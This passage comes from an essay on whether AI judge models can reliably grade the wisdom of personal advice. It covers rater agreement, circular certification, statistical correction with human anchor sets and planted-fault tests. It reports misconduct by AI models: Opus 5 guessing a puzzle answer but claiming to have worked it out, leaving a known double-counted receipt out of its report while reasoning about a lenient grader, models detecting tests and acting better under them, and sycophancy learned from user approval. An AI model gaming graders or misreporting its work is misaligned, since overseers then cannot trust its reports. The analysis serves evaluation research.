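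The other reading is that the models share a convention. Two models can both follow the rule of looking for words that mention the goal, whether or not that rule captures good counselling. A skilled counsellor might let the subject drop for one turn to keep the client talking. Chen, Shen and Tang acknowledge that a reply that looks like giving in may be a deliberate concession in the context of the whole session.

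The separate pairs of raters give some evidence about which reading is right:

| Raters compared | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with judge | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Coder 1 with coder 3 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Coder 1 with coder 2 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Coder 2 with coder 3 | −0.08 | 0.41 |
| Judge with coder 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Judge with coder 2 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Judge with coder 3 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

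Average human agreement on goal persistence is low because coder 2 gave high scores to pushy replies. Coders 1 and 3 agreed with each other almost as well as the two models did. So trained people can be fairly consistent on this scale, and the contrast between the models' 0.728 and the humans' 0.13 is misleading.

On relational attunement, the judge agrees with coders 1 and 3 about as well as they agree with each other. On goal persistence, its agreement with them is only 0.31 and 0.42, while theirs with each other is 0.65. A judge that was just a steadier version of these coders should come closer to 0.65. The models and these two coders seem to be measuring somewhat different things, though each pair is fairly consistent. This favours a shared convention for goal persistence, but 96 replies is a small sample, and it is easy to read too much into the best of three pairs.

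Coder 2 may not have been wrong, either. The researchers say this coder confused persistence with pushiness. But under the judges' instructions, a reply that lectures the client can still score 3 for persistence, because its faults belong on the other scale. The coders worked from a plain-language version of a shorter rubric, while the judges had a step-by-step procedure. Some of the models' extra agreement may therefore come from better instructions, and a fair comparison would give people the same ones.

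Chen, Shen and Tang also had the judge score real counsellors' replies from sessions that experts had rated as high or low in quality. Attunement averaged 1.56 in the good sessions and 0.49 in the poor ones, so the judge was detecting something that experts value. Goal persistence was slightly higher in the poor sessions (1.95 against 1.66). The researchers attribute this to poor counsellors pushing the goal too hard, which is plausible, but the judges' agreement on goal persistence still lacks the support that the experts' ratings give to attunement.

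Essay marking shows a similar pattern. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that human experts and three models from different developers gave to 141 literature reviews. The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts, and possibly more than the experts agreed among themselves. The models' scores for the use of connecting words were consistently more than a point away from the human ones on a 10-point scale, so averaging the three models would not have removed the difference.

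Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, put more trust in agreement between models. They took three human evaluations of computer-written text, each of which two other teams had repeated with conflicting results. In each case, groups of models agreed strongly with each other and with one of the two repeats. The researchers conclude that the other repeat is probably faulty. Their argument has some force, because the original human evaluation also agreed with the repeat that the models agreed with, and disagreed with the other.

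The agreement between the groups of models is weaker evidence than it looks. In one of the three cases, the researchers formed nine groups of four from only six models, so any two groups had at least two members in common. If the six models shared a bias, all nine groups would share it. The models were also rating qualities such as whether a summary contained the key information, for which the conventional judgment is likely to be the correct one.

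A developer can test a panel for a shared convention by writing replies that follow the convention but give worse advice than replies that don't. Suppose the person with the job offer says they want a decision that their partner can live with. One reply names that goal and then ignores it, saying, "I know you want a decision your partner can live with. Take the job, and they will adjust." Another asks, "What happened the last time one of you gave something up for the other?" This question could do much more to help the person reach the goal, though it never names it. If every judge on the panel gives the first reply the higher score for taking the partner seriously, their agreement is better evidence of how they read the rubric than of how good the advice is.

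## Can models of uncertain judgment certify their successors?

Developers already use existing models to judge new models' advice, and train new models on some of those judgments. If the judges all make the same mistake about what good advice is, a new model can learn that mistake and then score well because of it. Whether anyone would notice depends on what reason people had to trust the judges.

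### Grading real requests for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a full cycle of this kind. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they themselves should do, for example whether to take a job or move across the country. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these requests for guidance.

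An automatic classifier then checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the total, so they contributed about 3 of the 9 percentage points, more than any other topic. Anthropic chose to work on relationship guidance first.

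Avoiding sycophancy doesn't make an adviser wise, but the two are connected. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model shows little intellectual humility by agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. Chi and colleagues measured this kind of endorsement.

People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The researchers used the patterns they found, such as users giving a lot of one-sided detail, to build artificial relationship dilemmas for training. Claude wrote two responses to each dilemma, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, the document where Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants from the model.

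The researchers tested each new model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. This is a hard test, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models.

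The automated grader in this study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model than the ones it was assessing. Claude models found the problem, graded the training responses and measured the result. People adjusted the grader's instructions and checked a small subset of its verdicts, which helps catch obvious mistakes. But if Claude models tend to miss a certain kind of flattery, that kind would be missing from the original 9%, the training dilemmas and the final test.

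### How system cards score wisdom

Developers also use models as judges before releasing a new model. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes an automated audit based on about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model acts out each scenario twice with the model under test. It can play the user, change the model's instructions, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions. The audit used Mythos and a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards as investigators, and Mythos 5 as the judge.

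Ten of the dimensions are character traits, among them support for the user's autonomy, intellectual depth, warmth and condescension. The closest to a wisdom rating is "admirable behavior", which the card defines as "Wise or prosocial behavior", so a model could score well by being kind without being wise. The judge also scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so the average includes coding sessions and attempts at misuse. For this reason, Anthropic mainly uses the scores to compare models and warns that their absolute values are often hard to interpret. A high score for admirable behavior therefore doesn't show that a model gives wise advice about a marriage.

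Opus 5 scored better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on every character trait except warmth, condescension and a discouraging tone (labelled "wet blanket" in the card). So Mythos 5 rated another model's behaviour as more admirable than its own. This is some evidence against strong self-preference, although it doesn't rule out a preference for Claude models in general.

In this audit, the judge was at least as capable overall as the model it judged. A developer auditing its most capable model can't meet that condition unless it uses a better model from a competitor.

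OpenAI has given people a larger part in at least one comparable test, the medical benchmark HealthBench, which Pombal and colleagues used. Physicians wrote its criteria, and a GPT model marks whether each answer meets them. As in the study by Akyürek and colleagues, experts have already decided what a good answer contains, but personal dilemmas have no such recognised experts.

### What related evaluators can miss

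In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described that model as "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude." Much the same is true of Opus 5. Besides the investigators and the judge, Opus 4.8 supplied the summaries that Anthropic used to look for strange behaviour in about 1.5 million training episodes. When all these models come from one developer, they may agree because they were trained alike, so their agreement may be little evidence that they are right.

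Testing for favouritism might not reveal this. A Claude judge could be free of the label effect that Chae and colleagues found and still overlook the partner's interests whenever a Claude adviser does.

*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a guide from a computer scientist's research page, makes the stronger claim that most judge prompts so closely resemble the prompts that produced the answers that the judge has the same blind spots as the model it grades, which makes it ineffective. According to the guide, no improvement to the rubric helps, and the failure is easy to miss because the scores are high and look trustworthy.

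The point about silence is right and important, but "ineffective" goes too far for the audits. Mythos 5 found Opus 5 slightly more condescending than the other models, and people who tried early versions had complained about the same thing. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 found that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and omitted how the model behaves when directing other AI agents. Anthropic revised the draft in response. A related model can evidently find faults that its developer would want to know about. But people had already noticed these faults, and the internal discussions would not have revealed a blind spot that the models and the staff shared.

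The model under test may also behave better when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research. When asked which of two transcripts was real and which was an artificial copy, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time. The institute concluded that it couldn't be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the newest Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent ones. This could affect tests of advice too, since a neat three-sentence dilemma about a job abroad looks much more like a test than a real person's rambling account does.

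In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz suspects that the model's excellent results on welfare and alignment tests mainly show that it is "the best test taker". Anthropic's own assessments give some reason to distinguish test results from actual alignment. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the best audit scores of any model so far. Earlier that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents outside the audit, during cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents had nothing to do with personal advice, but they show that audit scores can improve while a developer becomes less confident in its models' alignment.

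### The circularity argument

Behind these worries is a more general argument:

1. A judge's verdict that a model gives wise advice counts as evidence only if there is reason to trust the judge on that question.
2. The reason must come from human raters or from another model.
3. Human raters may fail to recognise advice that is wiser than their own.
4. Another model's support counts only if there is reason to trust that model, so it needs the same kind of support itself.
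5. Therefore, no series of model verdicts can certify an adviser that is wiser than the people at the start of the series.

According to a summary on the blog kingjinsight, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed its constitution at an average of 5.8 out of 10, and 80% of its responses raised a version of this objection by pointing out that a model trained on the document is a poor judge of it. The objection is sound, but the model's responses don't independently confirm it, since the model has probably read many versions of it.

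Philosophers have studied the same problem in human knowledge. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston considered someone who tries to show that sense perception is reliable by listing occasions when they seemed to see something and it was really there. The person must rely on perception to accept these premises, even though the conclusion isn't one of them, as it would be in ordinary circular reasoning. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion, provided perception is in fact reliable, but he recognised that someone could defend a crystal ball in the same way.

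Jonathan Vogel's example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) is even closer to the case of a model judge. A driver named Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge without having any evidence that it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times without ever checking the tank, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Vogel argued that it can't give her knowledge that the gauge is reliable, even if it is.

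A developer would be doing the same thing if it asked a judge to compare answers A and B on 100 dilemmas, recorded the judge's picks as the wiser answers, and then reported that the judge had picked the wiser answer every time. A bad judge would score just as well as a good one. The mistake is easier to miss when last year's judge supplies the labels and the developer reports how often this year's judge agrees with them as "accuracy".

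### Does a judge need proof of its reliability?

Many philosophers would reject the first premise. A child can learn by looking that the cup is on the table without first proving that her eyesight is reliable. On this view, if a judge model is good at recognising wise advice, people can learn from its verdicts even if nobody has proved it reliable.

This may well be right about knowledge, but it doesn't help a developer tell which of two disagreeing judges is reliable. Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the practical side of this question in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, which announced a 2024 competition with the research group AI Impacts. He asked what might allow people and institutions to correctly trust wise advice from AI systems, and suggested proofs, audits and a track record as possibilities. The word "correctly" matters because people can also come to trust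 a bad adviser.

A verdict from an unproven judge can still be weak evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new adviser is wiser than the old one, and a 50% chance that the judge responds to wisdom rather than only to polish. The developer already knows that the new adviser writes more polished answers. The judge compares the two advisers on enough dilemmas for random errors to cancel out, and it rates the new one higher.

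If the new adviser is wiser, either kind of judge would prefer it. If it isn't, only the judge that responds to polish would, and there is a 50% chance that the developer has that one. The probability that the new adviser is wiser is therefore

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The verdict has raised the probability from 50% to 67%, so the circularity argument is wrong if it means that an unproven judge's verdict is worthless. But the argument is right that the verdict isn't enough for certification, which treats the judge's scores as sufficient evidence. Another million comparisons would leave the probability at 67%, because they can't show which kind of judge the developer has.

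### Can people and models get there in small steps?

The premise that people may not recognise wiser advice is most convincing when the advice is much wiser than their own. A person who would have written answer A might not appreciate a great counsellor's advice, but could probably see that answer B is a little better. A developer might therefore proceed gradually, with people checking a judge slightly better than they are, that judge checking a slightly better one, and so on. Teaching works somewhat like this, since students gradually learn to appreciate work they would once have found pointless.

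Small disagreements between successive judges can add up. Suppose each new judge's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with its predecessor's, which most developers would consider excellent. If each judge departs from its predecessor in ways unrelated to the earlier departures, the correlations multiply. After three steps, the correlation with the first judge is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

The correlation between the first and last models' scores can be much lower than the correlation at each step if every model departs from its predecessor in the same direction. Statisticians can treat a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees. Three such steps in the same direction make 77.5 degrees, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.22.

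For example, suppose the first judge scores advice only on humility, and each later judge gives somewhat more weight to polish. If humility and polish are unrelated and vary equally, the weights could change like this:

| Judge | Weight on humility | Weight on polish | Correlation with the first judge | Correlation if departures are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
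| Second | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Fourth | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

Each judge in the table after the first has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, yet the fourth scores advice almost entirely on polish. A fifth judge with the same correlation to the fourth could correlate negatively with the first.

A developer can discover such a shift by keeping the first judge and comparing every later one with it, but interpreting the shift is harder. If the first judge had rewarded only polish and its successors had learned to reward humility, the correlations would be the same even though the change was an improvement. A wiser successor has to disagree with the first judge somewhere. The scores alone can't show whether that disagreement is progress or drift, so small steps help only if someone can check whether they make the judging better.

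### Partly independent judges and fallible people

The premise that another model needs the same support as the first is also open to challenge. Two witnesses who have never met can support each other's stories even if nobody has vetted either, because they would be unlikely to invent the same details. Similarly, two models with different faults could support each other's judgments even if neither has a proven record.

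Agreement between judges is stronger evidence when their faults differ and when they agree in more detail. Two judges can easily both pick answer B by luck, but it is much less likely to be a coincidence if both remark, unprompted, that an answer leaves out the question of how long the partner must stay in the city. Models from different developers have learned from much of the same text, however, and Kim, Goel and their colleagues found that they often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

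The complaints about condescension are better evidence, because they came from people using Opus 5 for their own purposes. They are a reason to trust Mythos 5 on condescension, but it would be a stretch to trust it on wisdom for the same reason. A user can notice a superior tone at once but may take years to find out that the advice was bad.

Another reply is that people also cannot prove their own judgment is reliable without using it. A counsellor who recommends a wiser colleague, for example, has not been certified as wise. If the argument rules out model judges, it seems to rule out human ones too, yet people sometimes recognise advisers wiser than themselves.

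This reply works against anyone who demands a proof free of all circularity, because no judge could meet that standard. But it doesn't show that people and models deserve equal trust. People see how their friends' decisions turn out, and they have to live with the results of their own. A human judge's mistakes also tend to affect fewer people. A counsellor who always sides with the client against the partner harms only her own clients, and a colleague may notice. If a judge model does the same while grading training data, the new adviser can repeat the mistake in every conversation about a relationship.

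### How training turns a judge's errors into targets

Some of a judge's errors cancel out when a developer uses it only to measure an adviser. But if the developer trains the adviser on the judge's scores, the adviser learns to produce whatever scores well, including advice the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's wisdom and an unrelated error, and that both vary equally. The judge picks the better of two answers to each dilemma, and training makes answers like the winner more likely. On average, the winning answer is 0.4 standard deviations wiser than a typical one, and its error is 0.4 standard deviations more favourable. If the judge picks the best of 100 answers, both figures rise to about 1.8. In this simple case, stronger selection produces wiser answers, but it also increases the amount by which the score overstates the gain.

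The result can also be worse than that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one scoring model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller scoring models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well with the imitations. The scores from the imitations kept rising, but past a certain point the original model's scores fell. The experiment used general requests, and its "truth" was itself a model, so it shows how the process can go wrong but not how often it does for advice.

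Human approval can become a target in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

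More recently, Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training episodes found cases where the model tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred and neglected the task. On a puzzle about folding a cube, the model only guessed in its private reasoning that the answer was probably B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had worked this out.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one task, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would mention the overlap, but it left the overlap out of its final report. The tool's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the task had mentioned a grader. Most of the transcripts examined this way came from an early version of the model and had already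 been flagged as concerning by monitoring systems, so they don't show how common this is. In the audit, the finished model reasoned about pleasing a grader significantly less than the other models did, though the audit's judge can't detect reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

None of these cases involved personal advice. If the same behavior carried over, an adviser might learn that its judge rewards acknowledging missing facts. It could then open with "I don't know how firm 'cannot relocate' is" and recommend taking the job regardless.

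These invented figures for 100 conversations about relationships show how training could improve a score by more than it improves the advice:

| | Old adviser | New adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Openly takes the user's side (the judge notices) | 25 | 12 |
| Subtly takes the user's side (the judge misses it) | 10 | 18 |
| Rate that the judge reports | 25% | 12% |
| Actual rate | 35% | 30% |

The problem rate reported by the judge falls by half, but the actual rate falls by only a seventh. There is no evidence that this happened with Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's examples suggest real improvement. In one, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Still, we couldn't distinguish real improvement from the pattern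 in the table using the reported rates alone.

A score for one fault can also miss a new fault that appears in its place. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Training against sycophancy may not have caused the second change, but a developer that measured only sycophancy would have missed it.

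Anthropic tries to keep its tests separate from its training. With a few marked exceptions, the evaluations in the alignment section of the Opus 5 card don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training, and many cover behaviour that training doesn't directly target. This makes it harder for a model to do well by learning the test, but it gives less protection against errors shared by the training grader and the test judge, which are quite possible when both are Claude models.

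Training also makes the bad case in the chain of judges more likely. If an adviser learns from its judge to favor polish and later becomes a judge itself, it may reward polish more strongly than its predecessor did. The models it trains would then shift further toward polish.

### Should developers prefer reasoning that people can check?

One way to depend less on model judges is to build advisers whose reasoning people can check. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, a prize-winning entry in Cotton-Barratt's competition, proposes this for early advanced systems. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views intuitively. Intuitions are hard to justify, so other people have to take them on faith. The essay compares wisdom to the part of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that proposes promising moves at a glance, and careful reasoning to the part that searches through the moves that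 could follow.

The essay favors an AI like the philosopher Peter Singer, who works out the implications of common moral intuitions step by step, over one like the Dalai Lama, whose insights may be wise but are hard to verify. People would still make the overall moral judgments, with help from systems that reason very well and report their reasoning truthfully. They could later switch to wiser, less transparent systems once they have good reason to trust them.

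An intuitive adviser might tell the person with the job offer only, "Don't go. You would regret it." An adviser that explains its reasoning might say, "Your partner's course ends in eight months. If the employer can delay your start by six, you would be apart for two." The person can check both dates and the subtraction, so they don't need a judge model to certify the adviser.

The proposal depends on a narrow definition of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues treat metacognitive strategies as central to it, many of which an adviser can carry out openly, for example by saying which facts are missing. On their account, a wise adviser can therefore show its reasoning.

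Stated reasoning also explains a model's recommendation only if the model actually used it. The essay admits that people often invent reasons for an intuition afterwards, and Opus 5 did something similar with the cube puzzle. Checking invented reasons can still reveal a false date or a bad inference.

A harder problem is that advice can fail even when every step is sound. Cotton-Barratt describes wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. His example of cleverness without wisdom is a plan in which each step follows sensibly from the last, but the plan ends up working against its original purpose. An adviser could correctly calculate the salary, the rent, the flights home and the two months apart, and conclude that the person should go. Each step would pass inspection, but the person would still have to notice that the partner had never been asked, and decide how much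 that matters.

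## What evidence from outside the models can check a judge?

A developer can check a judge by having people rate a sample of the same advice, planting known faults in the advice, or tracking what happens to people who take it. Each of these methods adds evidence that no model produced. A fourth method, which only checks whether the judge's verdicts are consistent with each other, is the cheapest but can't show that the judge is right.

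### Correcting a judge with an anchor set

An anchor set is a sample of answers with trusted ratings or known outcomes, which a developer uses to check and correct a judge. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 pieces of advice from a new adviser and gives them an average of 4.1 out of 5. The developer has counsellors rate another 200, chosen at random from the same source. The counsellors' average is 3.6, while the judge gives the same 200 an average of 4.0. By the counsellors' standard the judge is 0.4 points too generous, so the developer corrects its overall average:

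4.1 + (3.6 − 4.0) = 3.7

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In general,

estimate = judge's mean on the unlabelled answers + mean of (human rating − judge's score) on the labelled answers

The judge scored the 200 labelled answers slightly lower than the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse advice. The correction allows for that difference, which the developer would ignore by simply reporting the counsellors' 3.6.

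Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the estimate, which determines the error bar:

variance = (variance of the judge's scores) / N + (variance of the human–judge gap) / n

N is the number of unlabelled answers and n is the number of labelled ones. Suppose the counsellors' ratings and the judge's scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.7. The gap between them then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6, and the estimate has a variance of 1/10,000 + 0.6/200 = 0.0031. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 0.11, so the adviser's average is probably between 3.59 and 3.81.

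Nearly all of that margin comes from the second term. The margin would still be 0.11 with a million judge scores, but it would fall to 0.06 with 800 human ratings. It depends on how much the gap varies from answer to answer. If a judge is always exactly 0.4 points too generous, the developer can easily correct it. But if it is a point too generous on half the answers and a point too harsh on the rest, the developer needs many human ratings to find out that it is right on average.

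A poor judge can make the estimate worse. The 200 human ratings alone have a margin of 0.14, but if the correlation were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the corrected estimate would have a margin of 0.15, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. Dorner and colleagues describe a version that avoids this problem by averaging the corrected estimate with the plain human mean, giving the corrected estimate less weight when the judge is less informative. With a correlation of 0.7, this version gives an estimate of 3.67.

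Developers can correct yes-or-no verdicts in a similar way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two error rates into its estimates: the share of real cases that the judge catches and the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. In the earlier invented example about relationship advice, the judge caught 71% of the old adviser's flattery, with no false alarms, and flagged 12 cases for the new adviser. Dividing 12 by 0.71 gives an estimate of about 17 cases. But the judge caught only 40% of the new adviser's subtler flattery, so the actual number was 30. A correction based on one adviser can therefore fail on its successor, so developers need human ratings for the new adviser too.

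Expert evaluations may be difficult to get. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate models on executive decisions, warns that a second group of experts would produce different numbers and that adding newer models gets harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts.

Using a model to fill in missing human scores weakens them as a check on a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges in software work, human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 items in one reference set, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The researchers acknowledge that their agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model. If a developer did this with advice, the "human–judge gap" would largely be a gap between two models, and it would not reveal errors that both made.

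Choosing carefully which items people label can save some human effort. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) compares an updated model with its old version and collects human labels only for items on which the two disagree. A judge can help choose which disagreements people look at first, provided every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. A biased judge can then waste labelling effort but can't invalidate the result. The method fits advice less well, because two advisers almost never write the same reply. A developer might count two replies as the same when both recommend taking a job, but one of them could still be much wiser.

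An anchor set can show whether a judge is too generous or too harsh, and it can help correct an adviser's average score. It doesn't make the judge reliable on any single answer. The correction also moves the scores towards whatever the human raters believe, so all the doubts about human ratings discussed earlier apply to it too.

### How many human ratings can a judge replace?

A developer might hope that a good judge would reduce the need for human ratings from thousands to dozens. Dorner and colleagues show that the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge scores, n true ratings are worth at most

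n / (1 − ρ²)

200 ratings are worth up to 267 if the correlation is 0.5, about 390 if it is 0.7, and more than 1,000 if it is 0.9.

The main theorem in "Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" covers judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. It assumes that both the true score of each answer and the judge's verdict are either pass or fail. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the adviser passes, then the squared correlation (ρ²) between its verdicts and the true scores can't exceed one half. Adding the judge's verdicts to a set of human ratings can therefore improve the estimate by at most as much as doubling the number of human ratings would.

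A small example shows why. Suppose 90 of 100 pieces of advice are acceptable and 10 are not, and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The judge makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers to find. These three judges all have 90% agreement with the truth:

| What the judge does | ρ² | Most that 200 human ratings can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones | 0.44 | 360 |
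| Rejects 5 bad answers and 5 good ones | 0.20 | 249 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 200 |

The third judge adds nothing, although its agreement rate is as good as the others'. Dorner and colleagues prove that no agreement rate below 100% guarantees any saving by itself.

Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. On a large multiple-choice test with pass-or-fail scores, the researchers found more than a doubling only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was less than a doubling for every model on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of general questions. The researchers also report that the gain in earlier work rarely exceeded 50%.

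The theorem only partly applies to wisdom ratings, because it assumes that the true verdict is pass or fail, whereas wisdom is usually rated from 1 to 5. The developer could set a pass mark, say 4, but whether the judge met the theorem's central condition, being "no better than the adviser", would then depend on that mark. If the mark were lenient enough for 95% of the advice to pass, almost every judge would meet the condition. If it were strict enough that only 40% passed, any judge that was right more than half the time would fail to meet it.

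The same problem arises with pairwise comparisons. In Park and colleagues' study of financial advice, the judge agreed with people on 78.7% of pairs. If a new adviser won 60% of its comparisons, the judge's accuracy would exceed the adviser's win rate, so the theorem would not apply, but the more general formula still would. Using the judge's kappa of about 0.57 as a rough stand-in for the correlation, 200 human ratings combined with the judge's ratings would be worth at most about 300 human ratings alone.

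Dorner and colleagues also assume that performing a task and judging it are about equally hard. If judging is much easier, a judge can further reduce the number of ratings needed. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the adviser, each rating could provide as much information as up to four ratings without the judge. A judge might have this advantage on a narrow criterion, such as whether the reply asks how long the partner must stay in the city. It seems less likely to have it when deciding which reply is wiser.

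The limit also assumes random sampling. Dividing the dilemmas into groups and sampling from each can help a little, but in the researchers' tests this rarely achieved more than a doubling either. The limit still holds when the judge gives graded scores, as long as the truth is pass or fail and the developer uses prediction-powered inference. It also applies to lay raters who stand in for counsellors.

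The theorem assumes that the human ratings are the truth, which is the assumption that fits this case worst. If the ratings are only counsellors' opinions, the theorem describes how cheaply a developer can estimate counsellors' average opinion. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with those ratings could save a lot of money on that estimate without helping to show whether the advice is wise.

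### Planting differences that the judge should notice

Two counsellors may disagree about whether answer B deserves a 3 or a 5, but they would probably agree that deleting its questions about the partner makes it worse. A developer can therefore test a judge by making a change whose effect on quality is clear and checking whether the score moves in the right direction. The padding and hedging tests described earlier work this way. To test how well a judge assesses wisdom, the most useful changes are to what the advice considers and how well it fits the case.

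The simplest test is to remove a crucial consideration from a reply. The developer takes a good reply about the job abroad, deletes the sentence that asks what the partner would lose, and has the judge score both versions. As a control, the developer deletes a less important sentence of equal length instead, such as one about shipping furniture. If the judge lowers its score in 45 of 50 dilemmas after the first kind of deletion and in 40 of 50 after the second, it is mostly reacting to missing text.

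Reversing the facts of the dilemma is a stronger test, because the advice itself doesn't change. These two replies suit different versions of the case:

| | Partner's training course ends in eight months | Partner is caring for a dying parent |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask for a later start, and plan on a few months apart." | 4 | 2 |
| "Turn it down unless they let you work from here." | 2 | 4 |

A judge that considers the facts should score each reply higher in the case it suits, roughly as in these invented scores. A judge that likes the first reply for its style will give it the same score in both columns. Length, tone and authorship can't explain a change in which reply scores higher, because each reply is word for word the same in both cases. People still have to agree which reply suits which case, and here some might say that a person should go even while the parent is dying.

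The third change adds empty balance, such as "There are good arguments on both sides, and both deserve respect." This sentence adds no information, so it shouldn't raise the score. If it does, the judge is probably rewarding wording that sounds like perspective integration rather than the skill itself.

Edits need careful control, or they will change more than the developer intends. The instructions in *When AI Gives Advice* for revising Reddit comments after expert review are a reasonable example to follow. They call for minimal changes, the same tone, and a length within 15% of the original. As with rewriting for a common style, a person should at least check a model's edits.

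To test GPT-4 as a judge, Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to a multiple-choice test and corrected some of the wrong ones. This gave them a series of hypothetical models that were certain to be better than the original. They then graded all of these models using GPT-4's answers as the key. Those answers were right 84% of the time, but the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

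The researchers also prove that with yes-or-no questions the ranking can reverse completely. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, as in Kim and colleagues' test, can't revise its answers. One model gets those 80 right and 5 more, and a better model gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks each extra right answer as wrong because its own answer differs, so it gives the first model 95 and the better one 90.

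For coaching, some evidence comes from replies that were broken by accident. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to coach dental hygiene students and had five judges score the feedback. In 35 cases the coach failed to stop, and nearly all of those replies ran on into repeated, unrelated or made-up text until they hit a length limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, four judges scored these replies 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than other replies by the same coach. The fifth, IBM's Granite-4.2-30B, scored both groups almost the same, with averages of 0.98 for the broken replies and 0.99 for the others.

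GPT-6.1 Sol gave the broken replies slightly higher scores for completeness. The researchers count this as a failure, though the feedback before the nonsense may have been complete. They didn't introduce the fault deliberately, and it appeared only in replies from one of the two base models they trained, so the size of the drops is hard to interpret. But a judge that gives full marks for relevance to a reply that ends in nonsense can't be trusted to notice a missing sentence about the partner.

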